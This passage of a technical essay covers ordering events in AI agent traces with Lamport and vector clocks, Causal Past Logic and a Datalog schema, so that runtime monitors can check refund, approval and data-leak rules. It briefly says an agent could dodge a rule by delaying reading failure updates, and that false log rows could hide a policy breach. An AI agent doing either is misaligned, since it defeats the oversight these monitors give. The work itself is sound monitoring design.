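Edges usually go missing because information travels outside the recorded messages. In OpenClaw's usual design, one agent serves several people, and all their conversations share a memory. A health detail from a private chat can surface when a manager asks about scheduling, although no message passed between the two conversations. Palumbo and colleagues removed this unrecorded path by splitting the assistant into four agents with separate files, connected only by a single monitored tool.

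### Lamport clocks

Following edges requires recursion, and one lost record can break a path. Logical clocks avoid both problems by storing a summary of each event's past with the event.

Lamport's 1978 paper, which introduced happens-before, also gives the simplest logical clock. Each process keeps a counter, increases it for every event and attaches it to every message. A process that receives a message sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own number and the message's. In the example this amounts to

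L(y) = 1 + the largest L(x) among the events x that y directly depends on,

with L(e1) = 1. The policy check result, e5, gets 4 and the order record, e8, gets 6. The model turn e11 read both, so it gets 7.

If x happens before y, then L(x) < L(y), because the number rises along every edge. But an event with a smaller number didn't necessarily happen first. The refund has 8 and the notes have 9, although they are concurrent. Branch A's approval request, e9, has 7 and so appears to precede the refund, although they are on alternative branches.

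A rule can still use these numbers to exclude influence. If L(x) is at least as large as L(y), then x can't have influenced y. The notes have 9 and the refund has 8, so R2 holds if it is about influence. This is partly luck, because if the main agent had taken two more steps before issuing the refund, the refund would have been numbered 10, and a rule could no longer have used the numbers to exclude influence from the notes.

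### Vector clocks

A vector clock keeps one counter for each stream instead of a single number. Each counter records how many events from its stream are in the current event's past, including the event itself. Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern developed the idea independently in the late 1980s.

To compute the example's vectors, we treat each sequential chain as a stream. The streams are the start (e1 and e2), the lookup (e3, e6, e7 and e8), the policy check (e4 and e5), branch A, branch B and S.

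| Event | Lamport clock | Start | Lookup | Check | A | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e11, the model starts S | 7 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| e12, S calls `read_file` | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| e13, the notes arrive | 9 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| e14, the refund | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| e15, S's report | 10 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| e16, the email | 11 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

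When a stream receives a message, it takes the larger of the two numbers in each column and then adds one to its own column. Before S's report arrived, the main agent had 2 for B and 0 for S. The report had 1 for B and 2 for S. The larger values are 2 and 2, and adding one to B for e15 gives 3 and 2.

Taking the larger number works because the events of one stream that precede a given event always form an unbroken stretch from the start of that stream. If one stretch contains the first two events of S and another contains none, together they contain the first two. The counts therefore describe an event's past completely. If x is event number k in stream c, x happens before a different event y exactly when y's count for c is at least k:

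```
Before(x, y) :- InStream(x, c, k), Count(y, c, n), k <= n, x != y.
```

This rule needs no recursion. The notes are the second event of S, and the refund's count for S is 0, so the notes did not come before the refund. The refund is the second event of B, and the notes' count for B is 1, so the refund did not come before the notes. The email's count for S is 2, so its past includes the notes, and R4 fails.

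When a rewind creates a second branch, each branch needs its own counter from the point where it begins. If the main agent kept one counter for both branches, the approval would be its fourth event. After the rewind, the program could restore the counter to 2, making the refund event 4, or continue from 4, making it event 6. Either way, the refund's count would be at least 4, so R3 would accept the abandoned approval.

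Vector clocks also cope well with lost records. If the record of e11 is lost, the edges listed earlier lose 40 of the 85 ordered pairs among the other fifteen events, whereas the vectors lose none. If S's transcript never reaches the log, the report's count of 2 for S shows that two events are missing, which separate counters for each agent can't show.

But vectors don't record the route that information took. Suppose subagent S reads the notes at n and writes a redacted version at k, and the main agent writes an email at m:

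```
first run:    n -> k -> m
second run:   n -> k -> m   and   n -> m
```

In the second run, the main agent also received the original notes. A version of R4 that permits emails based on redacted notes should allow the first email and forbid the second. The edges differ, but the vectors are identical because n comes before k and k before m in both runs. A format that stores only vectors therefore can't support this rule.

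The costs for the example compare as follows:

| Encoding | Stored for 16 events | Pairs put in order | Pairs wrongly ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log position | 16 numbers | 120 | 22 |
| Lamport clock | 16 numbers | 114 | 16 |
| Direct dependency edges | 18 edges | 98 | 0 |
| Vector clock | 96 numbers | 98 | 0 |

A Lamport clock stores one number per event, while a vector clock stores one number per stream for each event. Combining two vectors takes one comparison per stream. A trace with 10,000 events and 200 streams would contain two million vector clock numbers, although a program can leave out zeros and store only the entries that changed.

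Bernadette Charron-Bost proved in 1991 that N processes can require vectors with N entries if comparing the vectors entry by entry is to determine the order of events. Particular runs may need fewer, and three counters would be enough for the example. The start and branch A can share the lookup's counter, branch B can continue the policy check's, and S has its own.

### Causal Past Logic

Bollig uses vector clocks to let each agent check rules on its own, without a central log. His Causal Past Logic is part of ZipperGen, a framework that derives a program for each agent from one workflow written by a developer. A condition in this logic decides which branch of the workflow an agent takes. The agent that owns the decision evaluates the condition from its causal past.

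The logic has the usual "and", "or" and "not", together with four ways of looking back:

| Expression, at an event of agent A | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y φ | φ was true at A's previous event |
| φ S ψ | ψ was true at some event of A so far, and φ has been true at every event of A since |
| @B(φ) | φ was true at B's latest event in the current causal past |
| @B.x | The value of variable x at that event of B |

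If A has heard nothing from B, directly or through others, then @B(φ) is false, as is any basic condition that uses @B.x.

In the main example, an orchestrator sends a code change to a test runner and a security scanner, and a committer decides whether to merge it. The committer's condition is:

```
@TestRunner.candidate = candidate
and @Security.candidate = candidate
and @TestRunner( (status is neither failed nor pending) S (status = passed) )
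and @Security( (status is neither critical nor pending) S (status = cleared) )
```

The first two lines check that both results concern the version currently proposed for merging. The other two lines require a good result with no later bad one. When a reviewer starts on a new version, one event stores that version and sets the status to "pending", so a pass for the old version can't count for the new one.

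Suppose the required tests pass and the committer receives the result. The test runner then runs more tests, finds a failure and sends an update. While the update is in transit, the merge proposal reaches the committer. A log ordered by send time lists the pass, the failure and then the decision, so a monitor reading it blocks the merge. But the latest test result in the committer's causal past is still the pass, so the condition allows the merge when checked against that past.

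To evaluate such conditions, each agent keeps a vector clock and a table with a row for every agent it has heard from. Each row records which parts of the conditions were true at that agent's latest known event, along with any variables the conditions need. Every message carries the sender's clock and table. The recipient copies an agent's row only if the sender's count for that agent is higher than its own, so a message that arrives late can't overwrite newer information.

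"Since" doesn't require a stored history, because each event can compute it from the previous one:

φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true at the previous event.

Bollig proves that right after agent A's local monitor processes an event, the value it has calculated for each condition is true exactly when the condition holds at that event according to the logic's definition. The proof requires each message to carry the sender's monitor data from the moment of sending, but messages may arrive in any order. Bollig also checked the central definitions and the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent reports its status truthfully or that the developer chose the right condition.

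The merge condition took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, excluding the time to encode and send messages, and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a test with 16 basic conditions and four variables, going from two agents to 32 increased the data per message from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes.

### What had happened and what the agent could have known

Sources disagree about what a rule should take into account when judging an action in cases like the merge example. Bollig judges a decision by what its owner could have known. Palumbo and colleagues similarly define an action's context by what may have influenced it, not by its place in a log. AWS's gateway for agents instead checks each tool call against the gateway's own history, which includes results that the agent hasn't yet received.

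Judging a commit by what the committer knew lets the committer decide immediately, without asking a central service what else has happened. The verdict also doesn't depend on how a log orders concurrent events. In an investigation, this approach assigns responsibility fairly, because the committer had no evidence of the failure.

But a rule against merging broken code exists to protect the code. The damage is the same whether or not the committer knew about the failure, and a monitor that had already received the report could have prevented the merge. Judging a merge by what the committer knew also gives a badly behaved agent a reason to stay ignorant, because its condition would stay true if it could delay reading updates after the first pass. This matters especially for FORGE, because Palumbo and colleagues assume that agents may behave adversarially.

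Judging by what had happened is difficult because a monitor can use only the events it has received, and the failure report may still be on its way to the monitor too. During a run, the practical choice is between the agent's causal past and the monitor's. If the agent sends its request through the monitor, the monitor's causal past includes the agent's, because everything that came before the request also came before the monitor received it.

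With its larger past, a monitor may detect a failure that the agent has no record of, but it may also accept a passed check that the agent never received. A cautious merge rule can require a valid pass in the committer's past and no later failure in the monitor's.

Alternatively, the test runner could send a final message once it has finished all its tests, and the committer could wait for it. No test for that version could then fail later, so the two approaches would agree about the tests, but the merge would be slower.

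## Retries, replayed records and a combined schema

An encoding can only put events in order if the program can tell one event from another. In the example, e3 and e7 are both calls to `lookup_order` for order 17, and e7 is recorded as a retry of e3. Two such records could also come from separate requests with equal arguments, or from a single call logged twice.

R5 allows `lookup_order` to run once per request, so its verdict depends on which of these happened. It also depends on whether "request" means the model's request for a tool call or the user's request, e1:

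| What the two records are | R5, per tool request | R5, per user request |
|---|---|---|
| Two attempts at one tool request | Fails | Fails |
| Two tool requests with equal arguments | Holds | Fails |
| One call, written twice | Holds | Holds |

From here on, "request" in R5 means the model's request for a tool call.

### Identifying a call

Positions, links and timestamps aren't enough to distinguish a retry from a second requested lookup or a replayed record. Suppose the model had asked for the same lookup twice in e2, and the program had started the second lookup when the first timed out. Then e7 would still be at position 7, continue from e6 and start at 6.2 seconds. A copy of e3 could also have the same position, link and start time if the program links each record to the one above it and stamps it with the time of writing.

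Comparing arguments is also an unreliable way to identify retries. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal for tracing agent traffic in Kubernetes clusters, notes that agents often change the arguments, the prompt or even the tool when they retry.

Two identifiers are enough, one for the request and one for the attempt:

| What the two records are | Request identifier | Attempt identifier |
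|---|---|---|
| Two tool requests with equal arguments | Different | Different |
| Two attempts at one tool request | Same | Different |
| One call, written twice | Same | Same |

The program must assign both identifiers when the call happens. If it creates the attempt identifier only when it writes the record, every copy of that record looks like a new attempt.

The relation `AttemptOf(a, q, n)` means that call a is the nth execution of request q. If c1 is the lookup that the model asked for in e2, the example has two such facts for it:

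```
AttemptOf(e3, c1, 1).
AttemptOf(e7, c1, 2).
```

The model turn e2 can't serve as q because it also contains the request for the policy check. Many formats, including the message format in OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions, already give each tool request an identifier.

If the model receives the timeout and issues the lookup again, that is a new request under this definition, even though a person might call it a retry. A rule that limits such repeats would need another relation to link the two requests.

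### A call that timed out may have worked

The timeout at e6 shows only that the program stopped waiting. The lookup service may never have received the request, or it may have answered too late. R5 still fails if "runs" means that the program executed the tool, but if it means that the service did the work, the trace doesn't show whether R5 holds.

Retrying a lookup after a timeout is usually harmless, but a refund that times out and then succeeds on the second attempt may have paid the customer twice. A schema should therefore allow an attempt's effect to be unknown. Let `TookEffect(a)` mean that there is evidence that attempt `a` worked, and `NoEffect(a)` that there is evidence that it didn't, such as a rejection from the bank. If the only evidence is a timeout, neither holds.

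```
Repeat(a, b)    :- Refund(a), Refund(b), AttemptOf(a, q, m), AttemptOf(b, q, n), m < n.
PaidTwice(b)    :- Repeat(a, b), TookEffect(a), TookEffect(b).
MayPayTwice(b)  :- Repeat(a, b), not NoEffect(a), not NoEffect(b).
```

An auditor looking for proven losses would use `PaidTwice`, and a program deciding whether to retry would use `MayPayTwice`.

Temporal, a workflow engine that saves progress so work can resume after a crash, has the same problem. Its *Activity Definition* describes a worker that completes an activity (a function the worker runs) and crashes just before reporting the completion. The history contains no completion, so Temporal runs the activity again. Temporal guarantees that a workflow will observe one completion, but the activity may have run several times.

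The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that the program sends with every attempt at a payment. The payment service stores the key and ignores a second request with the same key. Temporal suggests building the key from the identifiers of the workflow run and the activity, which stay the same across attempts. The request identifier q can serve the same purpose in an agent trace.

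Rewinding a run can repeat an action despite its idempotency key. Temporal's *Events and Event History* explains that a reset ends the current run, copies its history up to the chosen point and continues in a new run. If the original run made a payment after that point, the new run may make it again, because the changed run identifier produces a new key and the payment service treats the request as a new payment.

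### How existing formats mark retries

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for HTTP spans* recommend creating one span each time a client sends a request. Every span after the first carries `http.request.resend_count`, which is 1 for the first resend and 2 for the second. The conventions advise against adding another span around all the attempts.

The count alone isn't enough to fill in `AttemptOf`. If two identical requests run in parallel inside one span and the client resends each once, the trace has two spans without a count and two with a count of 1, and the count doesn't show which resend belongs to which request. If no trace is in progress when the client sends the first request, the attempts also have different trace identifiers.

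Resends also differ from the retries R5 covers. The client increases the resend count when it follows a redirect or responds to an authorization challenge, so a redirected lookup could look like two attempts. The count also covers only resends within one call to the HTTP library. If the agent's own program calls the library again after a timeout, as it might at e7, neither span needs a count.

Yandex Cloud's *Retries* uses a layout that fits R5 better. One span covers the whole operation, and each attempt is a separate span inside it. The outer span then identifies the request, and the enclosure links supply `AttemptOf`.

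Kube Agentic Networking recommends linking attempts through a common trace identifier. But in its examples, the model call, the tool call and the gateway's checks all share one trace identifier, so it shows which run a retry belongs to but not whether a second lookup is a retry or unrelated to the first.

Temporal stores one summary of all the attempts. The four lookup events in the example would become three history events:

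```
ActivityTaskScheduled    lookup_order, order 17
ActivityTaskStarted      attempt 2, last failure: timeout
ActivityTaskCompleted    the order record
```

A checker can detect the breach of R5 from the attempt number, but only after the lookup has finished. While an activity is running or retrying, Temporal keeps only the first of these events in the history. The start event records only the most recent failure, so after five attempts the history would not show why the first three failed.

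This saves space, because Temporal would otherwise write three events for every attempt. Temporal terminates a workflow with more than 51,200 events, and at that rate a tool that kept failing could reach the limit after about 17,000 attempts.

Temporal uses a separate identifier, `requestId`, to avoid writing one event twice. When an activity starts, another service sends the history service a request to record the start. If the reply is lost and the request is sent again with the same `requestId`, the history service matches it to the start it already recorded and confirms it without writing a second event.

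Claude Code's transcripts contain less information about retries. Apache SkyWalking found 556 records of failed calls to the model provider, of which 48 had a real request identifier. Records of network connection failures had none. SkyWalking's converter therefore marks the retry state as unavailable and writes no relation between attempts.

### Copies in transcripts

According to *DAG-Based Message Architecture*, when a user resumes a session, Claude Code may copy the opening of the old session into the new session's file. Each copied record keeps its `uuid` but has the new session's identifier. For each `uuid`, the claude-code-log program keeps only the record from the earliest session.

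A blog post that Claude wrote at Jesse's request describes a different layout. Of 825 transcript files, 62 continued another session, and their copied records still had the old session's identifier. The post recommends keeping only the records whose session identifier matches the file name. This filter works for that layout but would keep the copies that claude-code-log describes. Keeping one record per `uuid` works for both layouts.

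Apache SkyWalking found that resuming a session in Claude Code versions 2.1.220 to 2.1.251 adds to the same file and creates no copies. One transcript continued after a gap of 659 hours. The three accounts may differ because they describe different versions of Claude Code.

Context compaction also produces copies. According to *DAG-Based Message Architecture*, these have new `uuid` values but keep the original's `parentUuid` and timestamp. Because the timestamps match, claude-code-log can tell the copies from real rewinds.

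Apache SkyWalking's measurements conflict with this account. The project found 1,533 pairs of duplicate records that shared a `uuid` as well as a timestamp. All were in main transcripts, and in the ten files it examined closely, each block of copies ended just before a compaction record. Either Claude Code has changed, or the two projects saw different cases. A careful reader would first remove records that repeat an identifier, then apply the timestamp test to the rest.

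The timestamp test would fail if Claude Code began giving copies new timestamps, because each copy would then look like a rewind. It could also drop a real branch if the clock was too coarse to give two records different timestamps.

It matters which copy a program keeps. The message was identical in every pair, but the prompt identifier differed in 538 pairs and the predecessor link in 40. The first copy often had more of the tool's output and never had less. Keeping the later copies would have discarded 43.4% of the captured tool output.

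Copies that aren't removed affect several rules. A copied lookup with a new identifier triggers a false alarm on R5, and a copied model turn can put two events from the same history on alternative branches. Before removing copies, SkyWalking found 441 tool requests that seemed to have more than one result. Afterwards, each of 103,503 requests had exactly one result.

### A combined schema

The following relations keep these distinctions apart:

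- `Event(e)` names an event, and further facts such as `Refund(e)` give its kind.
- `Pos(e, s, i)` puts e at position i in stream s.
- `ContinuesFrom(y, x)` is the predecessor link from y to x.
- `Encloses(s, t)` means that the job in stream t ran inside the job in stream s.
- `DependsOn(y, x)` means that x may have influenced y directly.
- `AttemptOf(a, q, n)` means that call a is the nth attempt at request q.
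- `Answers(r, c)` matches a result or error r to call c.
- `Start(c, t)` and `End(c, t)` give the times of a call. An unfinished call has only a start.

The example has these rows:

| Event | Kind | `Pos` | `ContinuesFrom` | `DependsOn` | `AttemptOf` | `Answers` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | User message | main, 1 | | | | |
| e2 | Model turn | main, 2 | e1 | e1 | | |
| e3 | Call, `lookup_order` | main, 3 | e2 | e2 | c1, 1 | |
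| e4 | Call, `policy_check` | main, 4 | e2 | e2 | c2, 1 | |
| e5 | Result, "passed" | main, 5 | e4 | e4 | | e4 |
| e6 | Timeout | main, 6 | e3 | e3 | | e3 |
| e7 | Call, `lookup_order` | main, 7 | e6 | e6 | c1, 2 | |
| e8 | Result, order record | main, 8 | e7 | e7 | | e7 |
| e9 | Model turn | main, 9 | e8 | e5, e8 | | |
| e10 | Approval | main, 10 | e9 | e9 | | |
| e11 | Model turn, starts S | main, 11 | e8 | e5, e8 | c3, 1 | |
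| e12 | Call, `read_file` | S, 1 | e11 | e11 | c4, 1 | |
| e13 | Result, customer notes | S, 2 | e12 | e12 | | e12 |
| e14 | Call, `issue_refund` | main, 12 | e11 | e11 | c5, 1 | |
| e15 | Result, S's report | main, 13 | e14 | e13, e14 | | e11 |
| e16 | Call, `send_email` | main, 14 | e15 | e15 | c6, 1 | |

The remaining rows are below. The times for S's job and for the email are new to the example.

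```
Encloses(main, S).
Start(e3, 1.0).    End(e3, 6.0).
Start(e4, 1.1).    End(e4, 2.4).
Start(e7, 6.2).    End(e7, 7.1).
Start(e11, 29.5).  End(e11, 44.0).
Start(e12, 30.0).  End(e12, 30.8).
Start(e14, 31.0).
Start(e16, 45.0).
```

Four relations follow from these rows:

```
Before(x, y) :- DependsOn(y, x).
Before(x, z) :- Before(x, y), DependsOn(z, y).

Path(x, x)   :- Event(x).
Path(x, z)   :- Path(x, y), ContinuesFrom(z, y).

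Alternative(x, y) :- Turn(x), Turn(y), x != y,
                     ContinuesFrom(x, p), ContinuesFrom(y, p),
                     Pos(x, s, i), Pos(y, s, j).
Excluded(x, y)    :- Alternative(a, b), Path(a, x), Path(b, y).
```

`Turn(x)` means that x is a user message or a model turn. An agent takes its turns one at a time, so two turns in one stream that continue from the same event must be alternatives. This rule applies to e9 and e11, but not to the parallel calls e3 and e4, which are not turns, or to e12 and e14, which are in different streams. `Excluded` then contains every pair with one event on each branch. The program must remove copies first, because a copied turn would otherwise count as an alternative.

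The five rules become:

```
Violates1(r) :- Refund(r), not Checked(r).
Checked(r)   :- Refund(r), Passed(p), Before(p, r).

Violates2(r) :- Refund(r), NotesResult(n), Before(n, r).

Violates3(r) :- Refund(r), not Approved(r).
Approved(r)  :- Refund(r), Approval(a), Before(a, r), not Excluded(a, r),
                Pos(a, s, i), Pos(r, t, j), Covers(s, t).
Covers(s, s) :- Pos(e, s, i).
Covers(s, u) :- Covers(s, t), Encloses(t, u).

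Violates4(m) :- Email(m), FromNotes(m).
FromNotes(e) :- NotesResult(e).
FromNotes(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), FromNotes(d).

Violates5(b) :- Lookup(a), Lookup(b), AttemptOf(a, q, m), AttemptOf(b, q, n), m < n.
```

If R2 is about clock time, it needs a different rule:

```
Violates2(r) :- Refund(r), NotesResult(n), Answers(n, c),
                End(c, s), Start(r, t), s < t.
```

| Rule | Deciding rows | Verdict |
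|---|---|---|
| R1 | e14 depends on e11, which depends on e5 | Holds |
| R2, influence | No path from e13 to e14 | Holds |
| R2, clock | The notes arrived at 30.8, the refund began at 31.0 | Fails |
| R3 | No path from e10 to e14 | Fails |
| R4 | e16 depends on e15, which depends on e13 | Fails |
| R5 | e3 and e7 are attempts 1 and 2 at c1 | Fails |

R3 uses two tests to define "the same task". `Excluded` rejects approvals from an abandoned branch, and `Covers` accepts an approval only if it belongs to the refund's job or to a job that encloses it. Because of `Excluded`, R3 still fails if the program logs the rewind as an event w, where w depends on e10, and e11 depends on w.

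### Checking the rows

A program should test the stored rows before using them to judge a run:

```
Cyclic(x)    :- Before(x, x).
Matched(r)   :- Answers(r, c), AttemptOf(c, q, n).
Unmatched(r) :- Result(r), not Matched(r).
Leak(x, y)   :- DependsOn(y, x), Excluded(x, y).
```

None of these should produce a fact. `Result` includes errors such as the timeout. `ContinuesFrom` and `Encloses` need the same cycle test as `DependsOn`.

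A cycle means at least one link is wrong. When claude-code-log finds a cycle among the predecessor links, it removes a link, logs a warning and treats the affected record as the start of a chain. It also removes links to records that don't exist. *DAG-Based Message Architecture* explains that the program does both before building its lists of children, so that following the links can't cause an endless loop. Removing links is sensible for displaying a conversation, but a rule checker shouldn't issue a verdict that depends on the removed link.

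A call can lack a result without being an error. The refund and the email in the example have none, and a run can stop while a tool is working. Apache SkyWalking found 7 unanswered calls among 79,418 in subagent transcripts, and each was on the last line of its file. An unanswered call in the middle of a transcript would be more suspicious.

`Leak` finds an event that depends directly on an event from an excluded branch. Influence can legitimately cross between branches through a user's memory, a file or a payment service. The program should log such a crossing as a separate event, such as the rewind w, with dependency edges on both sides but no predecessor link. This event belongs to neither branch, so `Leak` ignores it. Any remaining crossing comes from a wrong edge or from a hidden channel like the leftover model cache that Zhang and Yang found.

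Attempt numbers allow one more check. If a request has an attempt 2 but no attempt 1, a record is missing.

### When records are missing

Lost records are common. Claude Code deletes old transcripts. On the machine that Apache SkyWalking examined, 330 of the 345 sessions in the prompt history had no transcript left. In 12 of 41 session folders, the main transcript was gone but all the subagent files remained.

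If this happened to the example, only e12 and e13 would remain. The log would show that S read the customer notes, but it would contain no refund, email or lookup. A checker would find no violation of any of the five rules, although the run broke at least three of them. The checker therefore needs a third verdict, "undetermined".

Sometimes the remaining records show where something is missing. When a record refers to another that hasn't arrived, SkyWalking stores an open reference, which a later pass can resolve. Let `Open(x)` mean that event x has such a reference. R1 can then distinguish a missing check from a missing record:

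```
GapBefore(r) :- Open(r).
GapBefore(r) :- Open(x), Before(x, r).

Violates1(r) :- Refund(r), not Checked(r), not GapBefore(r).
Unknown1(r)  :- Refund(r), not Checked(r), GapBefore(r).
```

If e5 is lost, e11 has an open reference, so R1 is undetermined instead of violated. If S's transcript is lost, only e15 has an open reference. The refund's past is complete, so R1 still holds and R3 still fails. R4 is undetermined, because the missing records might have shown that S read the notes.

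R2, R4 and R5 are bans, so missing records cannot overturn a violation found in the remaining ones, provided those are correct. If the remaining records show no violation, the result is undetermined unless the relevant records are complete. For R1, a valid check shows that the refund it covers complied, but other refunds may be missing from the log.

R3 needs more care because it uses `not Excluded`. If the program logged the rewind but lost the link from e9 to e8, the engine could no longer derive that e10 and e14 were on alternative branches, and R3 would accept the abandoned approval. To prevent this, R3 should also require unbroken predecessor links from both the approval and the refund back to the start of the run.

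Open references can't reveal a lost record that no other record refers to. A program that decides whether to allow a payment should refuse it when the result is "undetermined", while an auditor should report the result as "undetermined".

### Costs and trust

Besides its positions, predecessor links and dependency edges, the example needs one enclosure link, seven attempts, five matches between results and calls, and 12 recorded times. Every predecessor link repeats a dependency edge, so the program could store each link as a mark on that edge.

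Identifiers take up space. Apache SkyWalking attributed 33.6% of 1,100 MB of Claude Code records to record identifiers, token counts and other surrounding fields, and 3.0% to messages and the assistant's text. Much of that 33.6% has nothing to do with order, so links and positions must take up less than a third of the total.

The harder problem is getting true values, because each relation depends on a different part of the software:

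| Relation | Who can supply it | What a false row can do |
|---|---|---|
| `Pos` | The program that writes the log | Put a check before a refund, under rules that use positions |
| `Start`, `End` | The program or gateway that runs the tool | Make an old check look recent |
| `ContinuesFrom` | The program that manages the conversation | Make an abandoned approval count |
| `Encloses` | The program that starts subagents | Give a subagent approvals from another job |
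| `DependsOn` | The program that builds each model input | Hide the use of the notes, or invent a valid check |
| `AttemptOf`, `Answers` | The code that makes and retries calls | Hide a second attempt, or match a result to the wrong call |

None of these rows should come from the language model, which doesn't see the program's retries and could be following hostile instructions from a tool result. Similarly, in a pre-release Temporal feature, the service records who triggered an event using the authenticated caller's identity, so client code can't forge that field. An authenticated program can still report other fields incorrectly, such as a dependency.

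For payments, an idempotency key provides an independent check on `AttemptOf`. If the program records a retry as a new request and sends a new key, the bank's records may show two payments. If it treats a new refund as a retry and reuses an old key, the bank ignores it and the customer doesn't get the money.
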